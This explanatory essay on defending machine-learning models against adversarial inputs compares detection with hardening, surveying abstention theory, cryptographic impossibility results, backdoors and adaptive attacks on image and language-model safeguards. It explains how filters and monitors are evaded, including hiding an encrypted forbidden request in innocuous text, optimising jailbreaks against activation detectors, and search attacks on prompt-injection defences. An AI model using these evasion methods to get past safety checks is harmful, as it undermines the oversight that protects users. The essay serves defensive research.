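Small changes are only one way to attack. Spammers who want to get explicit pictures past a filter may cover part of the picture with a large coloured rectangle, since they do not care whether people notice. Inputs far from anything in the training data can also occur without an attacker, as when lung scans began to show COVID-19.

No classifier can guarantee correct labels on inputs unlike its training data, because that data doesn't determine what the labels are. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Perturbations* that a learner can still limit its errors if it can abstain and sees the unlabeled test inputs before deciding which ones to answer.

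The learner must be able to abstain, or it would have to guess about inputs unlike any it has seen. It also needs to see the test inputs. Otherwise it would have to fix its rejection rule in advance, and an attacker who found one input that passed the rule and produced a wrong answer could send it repeatedly until nearly every answer was wrong. A thousand copies of one strange input are suspicious when seen together, even if a single copy looks harmless.

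Their algorithm, Rejectron, searches for such groups. Suppose a single measurement from 0 to 10 summarises each chest X-ray, and values above some threshold indicate pneumonia. In the training data, all healthy X-rays measure below 3 and all pneumonia X-rays above 7. A classifier trained on them puts the threshold at 5, but the true threshold is 4. An attacker discovers that the classifier wrongly labels an X-ray at 4.5 "healthy", and puts 100 copies of it into a batch with 900 ordinary X-rays. The hospital will tolerate wrong answers on 5% of the batch. Rejectron works as follows.

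1. It looks for another threshold that gives every training film the same label as the classifier, but disagrees with the classifier on as many test films as possible. A threshold just above 3 disagrees on all 100 copies, or 10% of the batch.
2. Since 10% is more than 5%, Rejectron rejects every film on which the two thresholds disagree, which means everything between 3 and 5.
3. It searches again among the remaining films. A threshold just below 7 would disagree with the classifier only between 5 and 7, where there are no test films. Nothing else disagrees on more than 5%, so Rejectron stops and the classifier labels the rest.

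The hospital gets answers for all 900 ordinary films and rejects the 100 copies. Rejectron does this without identifying the true threshold, which is 4. The true threshold fits all the training data, so it is always among the candidates in the search. If the classifier were still wrong on more than 5% of the batch, the true threshold would give different answers for those films, and the search would continue. Each round rejects more than 5% of the batch, so there must be fewer than 20 rounds. Ordinary films are fairly unlikely to be rejected because the algorithm never rejects a training film, and new films from the same source resemble the training films.

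### How strong the guarantee is

The size of the guarantee depends on how flexible the possible rules are. Theorists measure this by the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds d is 1. A threshold can put a single film on either side, but it cannot call the lower of two films pneumonia and the higher one healthy. With n labelled training films and n test films, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that gets wrong answers and the share of ordinary films that the system would reject are each at most

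ε = √( (2d/n) × log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

For threshold classifiers, ε is about 5.4% at 99% confidence with 10,000 films of each kind, and about 0.65% with a million of each. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the classifier, the training data and the algorithm, and changes every film in the batch.

The formula is of little use for neural networks, because their VC dimension is usually at least about as large as the number of weights. For a small network with a d of one million, ε stays above 100% until the hospital has more than 50 million labelled films. Real systems may do much better than the bound. In a small experiment on handwritten letters, a version of the algorithm trained on lower-case letters mostly rejected the capitals that the researchers mixed in, and was accurate on the letters it did classify.

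The guarantee also limits only the share of wrong answers, so it does not stop an attacker who needs just a few. If the attacker had sent 40 copies of the film instead of 100, the copies would have been about 4% of the batch, and Rejectron could have let all of them through. A few errors are tolerable in a spam filter, but a chatbot fails if it explains even once how to make a nerve agent.

The method also assumes that the correct labels follow one of the rules under consideration. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if the best rule is wrong on a share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee errors and rejections below roughly √η. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, that limit could be about 10%, ignoring constant factors.

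Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, got a better bound by putting a fixed price on each abstention, as Chow's rule does. Their learner considers every rule that fits the training labels, works out how much its choice of abstentions would cost if that rule were the true one, and makes the choice whose worst case is cheapest. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c, the average loss is at most

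c × (share of test inputs that the attacker changed) + (2d × log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n

The first term is the loss the hospital would incur if it knew which films the attacker had changed and abstained on exactly those. Not knowing adds only a small further loss. In the earlier hospital example, an error counted as a loss of 50 units and a referral as a loss of 1. If an attacker changes 10% of 10,000 films, the formula for thresholds gives an average loss of at most 0.28 units per film, of which 0.1 is for referrals. Rejectron's bound of 5.4% would allow 2.7 units per film for errors alone.

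### Faster algorithms and hostile streams

Rejectron must repeatedly find the rule that best fits a set of labels, some of them deliberately wrong. For many kinds of rule, nobody knows a fast way to do this. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) gave the first algorithms that handle several basic kinds, such as flat boundaries and decision trees, without the running time growing exponentially with the number of input features. They had to assume that the training data follow a standard pattern, such as a bell curve in every direction.

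*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) extended this to more complicated rules, including lists of alternatives such as "fever and cough, or rash and headache". The algorithm looks for a region where test inputs are much more common than training inputs, taking into account how the classifier labels them. It rejects everything in that region and searches again. For some curved boundaries, the running time now grows as a power of the number of features, whereas the best earlier method took exponential time. Without assumptions about the training data, the problem probably remains intractable even for very simple rules. All of these rules are far simpler than an image classifier or a language model.

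Many systems must respond to each input as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, studied a stream of inputs into which an attacker can insert any number of its own. The learner must answer or abstain on each input, and then learns the correct label. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the attacker did not insert that input.

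If the learner knows what ordinary inputs look like, it can make few mistakes while rarely abstaining on ordinary inputs. For each input, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain if the label were A and if it were B. It abstains if both labels would leave a lot of uncertainty, and otherwise predicts the label that would leave more. Each mistake removes at least a quarter of the remaining uncertainty, which limits how many mistakes it can make. For threshold classifiers and a stream of a million inputs, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes, however the attacker behaves, and on average abstains on at most two ordinary inputs.

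The learner does much worse if it has to work out what is ordinary from the contaminated stream. Blanchard and colleagues proved that it can then make fewer mistakes only by making more false abstentions. For thresholds, the best balance is roughly the square root of the stream's length for each kind of error, or about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 false abstentions in a stream of a million inputs, ignoring constants. The previous best method guaranteed only about 30,000. The exact result assumes that the attacker chose its inputs in advance. For some kinds of rule, including flat boundaries, the proven guarantees are nearly as good against attackers who respond to the learner.

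### Why the theorems agree

Tramèr's theorem suggests that detection is about as hard as classification, while Goldwasser and colleagues show that detection can succeed where classification is impossible. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because they apply to different settings.

| | Tramèr | Goldwasser and colleagues | Blanchard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may send | Ordinary inputs with small changes | Anything | Anything |
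| What the system sees before it answers | One input | The whole batch, without labels | The current input and the correct labels of earlier ones |
| What counts against it | Any ordinary input for which some attack works | The share of wrong answers in the batch | The number of wrong answers |

The most important difference is when the rejection rule is chosen. Tramèr's detector has a fixed rule, and the attacker can then try every change to every input. Rejectron chooses its rule after the attacker has sent the batch. It chose to reject films between 3 and 5 because the batch contained 100 copies at 4.5, and it would have chosen a different rule for a different batch. Tramèr's construction needs a fixed detector that resists every attack at once, which Rejectron never produces.

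All three contests treat rejecting an attacked input as a success and rejecting an ordinary one as a failure. This scoring makes some trade-offs unavoidable. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proved that if a classifier's boundaries stay fixed, widening its abstention region always reduces its errors under attack and increases its errors on ordinary inputs. This follows from the paper's definitions, which count an abstention as an error only on ordinary inputs.

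Suppose an attacker slightly changes every film in a hospital. Rejectron may reject the whole batch and still meet its guarantee, but the radiologists would then have to read every film themselves. Kalai and Kanade acknowledge that their algorithms are not robust to small changes and may at best abstain on them. A hardened classifier could still read most of the films, so the theorems support detection more strongly for strange inputs than for subtle ones.

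### When withstanding is the easier task

Cryptographers have built tasks on which detection fails completely. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025, revised October 2026) shows how to add this weakness to any classification task. Each input carries an encrypted bit, and the correct label flips if the bit is 1. In ordinary data the bit is always 0, so a model can learn the task by ignoring it. An attacker encrypts a random bit instead. Without the secret key, nobody can tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1, so the defender cannot detect the attack and can do no better than guess the label.

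Both designs fail on that task. Gluch et al. show in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that tasks with a bounded VC dimension have defences against all attackers, so this kind of attack requires a more complicated task.

A system can sometimes withstand an attack that it cannot detect. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compared detection with mitigation, which means giving a correct answer to the attacked input. They proved the two equivalent for classification, however. Mitigation makes detection possible there because a system that can work out the correct label can compare it with the model's label and raise an alarm if they differ.

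The comparison works because an image has only one correct label. An email has many good summaries, so a difference between two summaries does not mean that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task with many correct answers for which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming certain cryptographic tools are secure.

The revised paper describes a task of this kind. Each question is a stage in a long computation, and a correct answer is any stage far enough ahead. For example, if the question is stage 10,000, the answer must be stage 10,100 or later. Nobody can reach a late stage without computing each step in turn. Half of the questions are encrypted in a way that hides the stage but still lets anyone continue the computation.

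A fixed model can answer questions only up to a limit set by the computation done in training. An attacker can feed the model's answers back to it as new questions until it fails, then send a question it fails on in encrypted form. This question looks like any other encrypted question, so a detector that flagged it would have to flag ordinary ones too. A system that does some new computation after the question arrives can compute the required number of steps forward from the encrypted stage and answer correctly, without learning whether it was attacked.

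Gluch and colleagues connect this with Zaremba and colleagues' finding that language models often resist attacks better when they reason for longer. The connection is loose, because the successful defence in the proof answers without using the trained model at all, so it is not really a model reasoning for longer. For image classifiers, extra computation at answer time has been disappointing. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and others in which no such defence did better than a fixed one against adaptive attacks, and all of them needed more computation. This fits Tramèr's guess that slow computation adds little robustness for images.

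*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to defend against a flaw without detecting it. The flaw is a backdoor, which someone plants in a model to make it fail on chosen inputs, and which can be impossible to detect. Suppose a model should multiply its input by 3, but someone has made it give a wrong answer for 7. A user who wants the answer for 7 picks a random number, say 52, asks the model about 59 (7 + 52) and 52, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The result is 177 − 156 = 21, which is correct, and the user never had to ask about 7 or know that the model fails on it. The method only works when the correct answers are related by a simple mathematical rule, and tasks such as reading an X-ray or summarising an email have no such rule.

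### Filters weaker than the model

Operators usually want a filter to use much less compute than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, every such prompt filter can fail.

The attack uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The attacker multiplies two large secret primes to get a number n, picks another number r, and asks for the result of squaring r a billion times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help.

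The attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in a harmless-looking text. A program that writes text makes many random choices, and the attacker uses these to encode the bits. If "dog" and "cat" would fit equally well, the attacker writes "dog" for a 0 and "cat" for a 1. Encrypted bits look random, so the finished text looks like one the program might have written without a hidden message. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, and it has no other way to tell the text from a harmless one.

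The proof relies on a model built to look for hidden puzzles, which Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. They reply that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses turn into real ones, such as the flaw that let a thief steal more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. But they go further than their theorem when they conclude that filtering harmful prompts without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle. The theorem shows that some models defeat every weaker filter, and leaves open whether ordinary chatbots do.

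The idea behind the theorem also applies to ordinary chatbots in a milder form. Whenever a model can decode a disguise that its filter cannot, an attacker can use the disguise to get past the filter. Some of the jailbreaks that beat Anthropic's 2025 classifiers worked roughly this way. The theorem only partly applies to Anthropic's 2026 design, because its probe reads the model's own activations and so benefits from the model's decoding. Its classifiers also read the answer, so they don't need to decode the prompt if the answer is plainly worded.

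Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filters on answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies when the text itself does not reveal the harm. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that a filter is trivial to build when anyone can easily tell that an answer is harmful by reading it. Instructions for making a weapon are closer to this easy case, unless the model has disguised them.

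These results give some support to hardening, since they favour putting the judgment inside the model. But the proofs do not show that hardening works. The models in them are malicious by construction, and Ball and colleagues offer no way to train the malice out.

### What carries over to text

Tramèr's theorem requires a measure of distance between inputs, and there is no agreed one for text. Counting changed words obeys the triangle inequality, so the theorem would technically apply, but changing a single word can reverse the right response. A chatbot might have to answer "Which of these chemicals are safe to mix?" and refuse "Which of these chemicals are deadly to mix?" In that case, no detector robust to one-word changes could handle both questions correctly. A jailbreak can also change every word of a request and keep its meaning. Distance in meaning would be a better measure, but nobody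 has one precise enough for a proof. Tramèr notes a similar obstacle for stickers and other patches on images, because the usual measure of their size does not obey the triangle inequality.

The twofold advantage of detection also disappears for jailbreaks. Detection had this advantage because a detector could reject inputs halfway between two classes, while a classifier had to label them. A chatbot can in effect reject a doubtful request by refusing it, so the option to reject gives a separate detector no advantage.

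The result on tasks with many correct answers is more relevant to prompt injection. When an assistant extracts an account number from an invoice, there is one right answer, so a different number from a second system is a reason to raise an alarm. Two systems asked to write a summary, however, will produce different text even when nobody is attacking. Comparing outputs may therefore detect attacks better on narrow tasks than on open-ended ones, although the proofs concern artificial tasks and do not establish this for language models.

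The theorems about arbitrary inputs do not rely on a measure of distance between inputs. Their main idea is that a group of inputs can be suspicious even when no single one is. This suits a company that sees millions of prompts a day and can look for a new jailbreak as it spreads. The numerical guarantees do not carry over to language models, which are too flexible for the bounds to be meaningful. Group detection also does not help against an attacker who uses a private jailbreak only once, because there is no group to find.

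For images, a fast version of Tramèr's construction would settle the question. It would turn any fast detector into an equally fast classifier that is robust at half the distance, so detection's advantage would be at most twofold. Tramèr considers this implausible with the present approach, because the search is too hard. A fast detector that clearly outperformed the one implied by the best classifier would suggest instead that detection is easier. On CIFAR-10, the 2024 record network implies a slow detector with about 74% robust accuracy against changes of 16 levels. If a fast detector kept 85% against the same changes through several years of adaptive attacks, that conclusion would be hard to deny.

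Gluch and colleagues proved that every learnable classification task allows either a defence or an attack that fools any defender who has much less computing power than the attacker. They leave open whether this also holds for tasks with many correct answers, such as generating text. Researchers could still compare the two approaches in practice by giving a detector and a hardened model the same computing budget, setting both to refuse the same share of harmless requests, and letting the same attackers adapt to each.

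## What happens when attackers adapt to the defence?

Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly studied how published defences work and designed new attacks against them. Almost every defence failed, whether it detected attacks or hardened the model. The main exception is adversarial training of image classifiers, which still gives partial protection. People attacking commercial chatbots get less information and can lose their accounts. Skilled attackers still get past the best chatbot defences, but doing so takes hours of work instead of minutes.

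### Ten detectors of altered images

In 2017 several teams were trying to detect altered images because attempts to classify them correctly had worked poorly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Each detector relied on a property that was supposed to distinguish altered images from ordinary ones.

Three of the detectors were neural networks trained on both ordinary and adversarial images. Three used principal component analysis, which describes an image as a sum of standard patterns. They either looked for unusual amounts of the minor patterns or restricted the classifier to the major ones. Two compared images statistically with ordinary ones. The remaining two assumed that an attack is easily disrupted, so one blurred the image before classifying it and the other switched off random parts of the network to see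 whether the answer changed.

Some of these properties were specific to the test images. One detector worked on handwritten digits because their border pixels are nearly always zero and the attacks had changed them slightly. An attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the same detector could not distinguish altered images from ordinary ones. Another test examined sets of images rather than single ones, but could not distinguish a set of 10,000 altered photographs from ordinary ones.

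Carlini and Wagner considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the kind of detector and how its builders trained it, but does not have the trained detector or its exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's weights.

With perfect knowledge, an attacker can treat the classifier and the detector as a single network. For a classifier with ten labels, Carlini and Wagner added an eleventh, "suspect", with this score:

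suspect score = (D + 1) × (highest score among the ten ordinary labels)

D is the detector's output, which is positive when the detector flags the image. As long as the highest ordinary score is positive, "suspect" gets the top score exactly when the detector flags the image. To pass off a 3 as an 8, the attacker runs a standard attack on the combined network with "8" as the target. If the attack succeeds, the classifier labels the image an 8 and the detector doesn't flag it.

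An image that fools both the classifier and the detector usually exists because the attacker can change hundreds or thousands of pixels and has only two results to control. Suppose lightening one pixel raises the wrong label's score by 3 and the detector's output by 2, while lightening another raises the score by 2 and lowers the detector's output by 2. Lightening both raises the score by 5 and leaves the detector's output unchanged.

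| Detector and images | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Network with an extra "attack" label, digits | Detects 98.5% of attacks | All attacks succeed, with changes 10% larger |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers, CIFAR-10 | Detects 81%, with 28% false alarms | Attacks succeed, with changes 34% larger |
| Blurring, digits | Stops 80% of the weaker attacks | Attacks succeed, with no larger changes |
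| Switching off random parts, CIFAR-10 | Detects 95% | Attacks succeed, with changes about five times larger |

Even the changes in the last row were invisible to people. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one they had not completely broken. It caught 60% of the images altered by their first attack. Their formula had given that attack little useful guidance, so they looked instead for changes that would fool many randomly thinned copies of the network at once. This second attack succeeded 98% of the time. A builder who had tried only the first attack would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

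Keeping the detector's weights secret helped very little. In one test, the attacker and defender each trained a version of the defended network on a different half of the data, and 98% of the attacks that worked on the attacker's version also worked on the defender's. The changes to the inputs were only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner also found that detectors made from neural networks were among the least effective, which did not surprise them because the attacker had already fooled one neural network.

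### Thirteen defences with better tests

Builders responded to the criticism by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. The researchers attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Some of these defences detected attacks, and others changed the classifier.

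In many cases the builders had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it for the new one. One defence, for example, kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image then made the network's scores change abruptly, so an attacker could no longer work out how to change each pixel. But the network still had its weaknesses, and an attacker can find them by trying changes to the image and looking only at the network's outputs.

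Several of the detectors examine the network's internal description of an image. An attacker can defeat this kind of detector by, for example, adjusting a photograph of a cat until its internal description matches that of an ordinary photograph of a dog. The classifier then labels the cat "dog", and the detector finds nothing unusual in the description.

Some researchers hardened networks by combining adversarial training with a new component, and reported that the combination worked better than either part alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the new component obstructs the attack used in training, the network trains on weak attacks and does not learn to resist strong ones.

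*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break each new image defence. It reports that adversarial training is still robust in tests but scales poorly to large models. None of the detectors in these studies held up as well, so hardening has the better record against small changes to images.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because a person has to study each defence and tune the attack to it. Five years later, attacks on language models needed less of this manual work.

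### Twelve defences for language models

Language-model developers at first repeated the mistakes of 2017. Nasr and colleagues describe how most of them tested a new defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a standard attack with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence. In October 2025 the team, which included members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on twelve defences, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

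The four kinds of attack all followed the same cycle of proposing an input, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. Gradient attacks use the model's weights to estimate which words to change, but they remain unreliable for text. Reinforcement-learning attacks train a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for better scores. Search attacks have a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. In the fourth kind, humans devised the attacks themselves.

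| Family | Defence | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search | Over 95% |
| Extra instructions | RPO | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | Over 90% |
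| Filters | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Secret signals | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Secret signals | MELON | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

The two defences based on secret signals assume that the attacker does not know how they check an input. Data Sentinel gives a model the untrusted text along with an instruction to ignore it and repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably changed its behaviour. MELON runs an assistant twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the assistant takes the same action in both runs, an instruction in the untrusted text probably caused it. The search attack found instructions that took effect only in the first run. Secrecy gave MELON little protection, since the attack succeeded 76% of the time without any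 information about the defence and 95% of the time once the attacking model had a full description.

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking defences by these figures, because they tested each defence mostly on the tasks its builders had used. They also gave the search attack each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker would rarely see. This score showed when a rewording had made an input slightly less suspicious, even if the filter still blocked it.

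The defences they tested on AgentDojo, the set of assistant tasks also used to test CaMeL, can be compared more closely. The table shows results for one model, Llama-3.3-70B, on the same group of tasks. Meta-SecAlign is a hardened version of that model. The last column gives the median number of tries before the first success, excluding cases where 800 tries were not enough.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of search | Median tries |
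|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| PromptGuard | 58% | 35% | 99% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 29% | 31% | 94% | 22 |
| Model Armor | 51% | 33% | 82% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 31% | 1% | 61% | 45 |
| Meta-SecAlign and PIGuard | 38% | 0% | 64% | 93 |

PIGuard blocked the most attacks of any single defence, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. A looser threshold would have let the assistant complete more tasks, but presumably would also have let more attacks through. Meta-SecAlign did not reduce the number of tasks completed, and it more than doubled the number of tries attackers needed, but they still nearly always succeeded. Using both defences roughly doubled the number of tries attackers needed compared with PIGuard alone, but did not lower their success rate.

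The choice of underlying model mattered as much as most of the defences. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted every fixed attack, but the search succeeded against it 75% of the time, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A builder who tested only fixed attacks would not have found this weakness in GPT-5 Mini.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems that plan before they read untrusted text, because attacks on most of the chosen tasks were bound to fail.

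### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes that more than 500 people joined. Each participant wrote text for an assistant to read, watched what the assistant did and tried again. They did not know which challenges included a defence. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69% within 800 tries.

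This comparison somewhat overstates how well people do, since it sets a crowd against one run of the automated search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Even so, a builder who tests a defence only with automated attacks will miss some attacks that people find.

Most individual attempts failed. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.4%, or about one in 250, succeeded against the same model with MELON. That difference would have mattered a great deal if attackers had risked losing an account with each failure. In other challenges, the success rate was higher with a defence than without one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it was 44% with Spotlighting and 29% without it. The rates are a poor measure of how much any defence helped, because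 participants chose which challenges to attempt and the prizes encouraged them to resubmit shorter versions of attacks that already worked.

### Detectors that read activations

Most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested were small text classifiers. Detectors that use a model's activations, like the probe in Anthropic's 2026 system, might be harder to fool. In June 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested four such detectors and a new one of their own, MTK, on two older open models (*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*).

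They adapted GCG, the attack that adds a string of characters to a forbidden request, so that it minimises a weighted sum:

(1 − λ) × (the model's reluctance to comply) + λ × (the detector's suspicion)

With λ at 0.1 or 0.05, the search puts most of its weight on getting an answer, but the small weight on evading the detector was enough. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught after Zhang and colleagues set its threshold to allow about 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts.

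| Detector | Ordinary GCG, Llama-2-7B | Adapted GCG, Llama-2-7B | Adapted GCG, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

An attacker needs to evade the detector and get a harmful answer. The adapted attack did both 60% of the time on Llama and 88% on Vicuna, averaged over the four older detectors. Against MTK, it did both 17% of the time on Llama and 13% on Vicuna.

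At every layer of the model, MTK ranks a collection of harmless and harmful prompts by similarity to the new prompt and records how high the harmless ones rank. Harmless prompts tend to stay close to other harmless prompts throughout, while a jailbreak often starts near the harmful ones and moves away from them in later layers. To evade MTK, an attacker has to imitate the pattern of a harmless prompt across all layers, whereas the older detectors mostly examine one layer or a few.

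MTK may not hold up as well as these figures suggest. A ranking changes in jumps, so a gradient attack cannot optimise against it directly, and Zhang and colleagues attacked a distance-based approximation instead. The same obstacle made some of the image defences of 2020 look stronger than they were. Zhang and colleagues also designed both the detector and the attacks on it. MTK is promising, but similar results have often failed to last, and other teams still need to test it against search, reinforcement learning and human attackers.

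The attacks on the older detectors, however, required the model's weights, which an outsider attacking Claude or ChatGPT does not have. The results show that reading activations does not by itself make a detector robust, but not how easily someone could fool an activation probe through an ordinary account.

### Neither design wins

The hardened models that Nasr and colleagues tested failed just as badly as the filters, so the filters' failure is not an argument for hardening. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors share the weaknesses of other neural networks, but hardened models are neural networks too. Circuit breakers and StruQ, which are both hardening methods, did worse than any of the filters, though their tests were different.

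The better argument for hardening is that adversarial training, which continually updates the attacks it trains on, has remained effective for image models. Nasr and colleagues compare circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign with early image defences that trained on fixed or weak attacks. Nobody has yet shown that a language model trained against strong, continually updated attacks would do much better.

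The twelve defences were also mostly research prototypes or small filters that a company can add cheaply. Anthropic's classifiers withstood far more attempts by paid attackers, although the attackers did get past them. The 2025 results are good evidence that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks means little, but weaker evidence about what a company can achieve with a large team and daily reports of new attacks.

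### How much work a jailbreak takes

Nasr and colleagues gave attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could fail at all. A company running a chatbot also needs to know how much effort a successful attack takes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this by recording how long experts take to find universal jailbreaks.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reports that the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system, using a publicly known weakness. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new kind of jailbreak, about 40 times as much work. In both cases the jailbroken model's answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

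AISI credits the improvement to several measures together, including OpenAI's training of models to reason about their rules, Anthropic's classifiers and faster repair of known jailbreaks. The comparison therefore supports using more safeguards, but it doesn't show how much detection and hardening each contributed. It also covers only two systems, in the field that developers defend most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

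More capable models are not automatically harder to attack. AISI found that models' scores on a science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. A capable model can be easier to exploit if it can read a language or code that its weaker monitor cannot, as one would expect from the theorems about filters.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 AISI still got through a leading model's safeguards, taking six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. In February, AISI had announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert work may become a less useful measure of a safeguard's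 strength.

Researchers can also measure difficulty in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and tested combinations of them on four leading models. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
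|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

For the two models that withstood the test, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, the research group that ran it, estimates that finding a universal jailbreak this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. Skill made a large difference on Gemini, where 46% of the experts' combinations were universal, compared with 1.8% of the random ones.

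The $14,000 is a minimum for one method of attack, and attackers may have cheaper ones. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the target's responses. They also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 with their combinations, whereas AISI's experts had found one in six hours. The safeguards may have changed between the two tests, but one would expect this difference if adaptive attackers find weaknesses that fixed attacks miss.

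### Making attackers pay for each try

Operators can make it harder for attackers to learn from failed attempts. A filter that returns only a refusal reveals much less than one that returns a confidence score. Nasr and colleagues say that an automated attack becomes close to a random search when its only feedback is success or failure. They got around this by using another model to rate the attack's progress from the target's replies, so hiding scores helps most when the refusal is also short and always the same.

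Limiting the number of attempts also helps if an attack takes many. Suppose an operator closes an account after 20 failed attacks. Based on the median figures for Llama-3.3-70B, a typical successful attack would need one account against the undefended model and five against Meta-SecAlign with PIGuard. An attacker can open five accounts, but an operator can make that slow and risky by checking identities or payment details. This calculation assumes that the operator notices every failure, but an attacker planning a prompt injection may be able to practise on a private copy of an open model, where the operator can't see the failures.

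When attackers adapt, detection has an advantage that its success rate does not measure, because each flagged attempt leaves a record. If a hardened assistant ignores a planted instruction and finishes its task, the operator may never learn of the attempt. A hardened chatbot's refusals leave some trace, but operators would need another classifier to tell which ones were caused by attacks.

OpenAI trained its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk, and retested it on jailbreaks found in earlier models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that new training had raised the share of hacking jailbreaks its models refused from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

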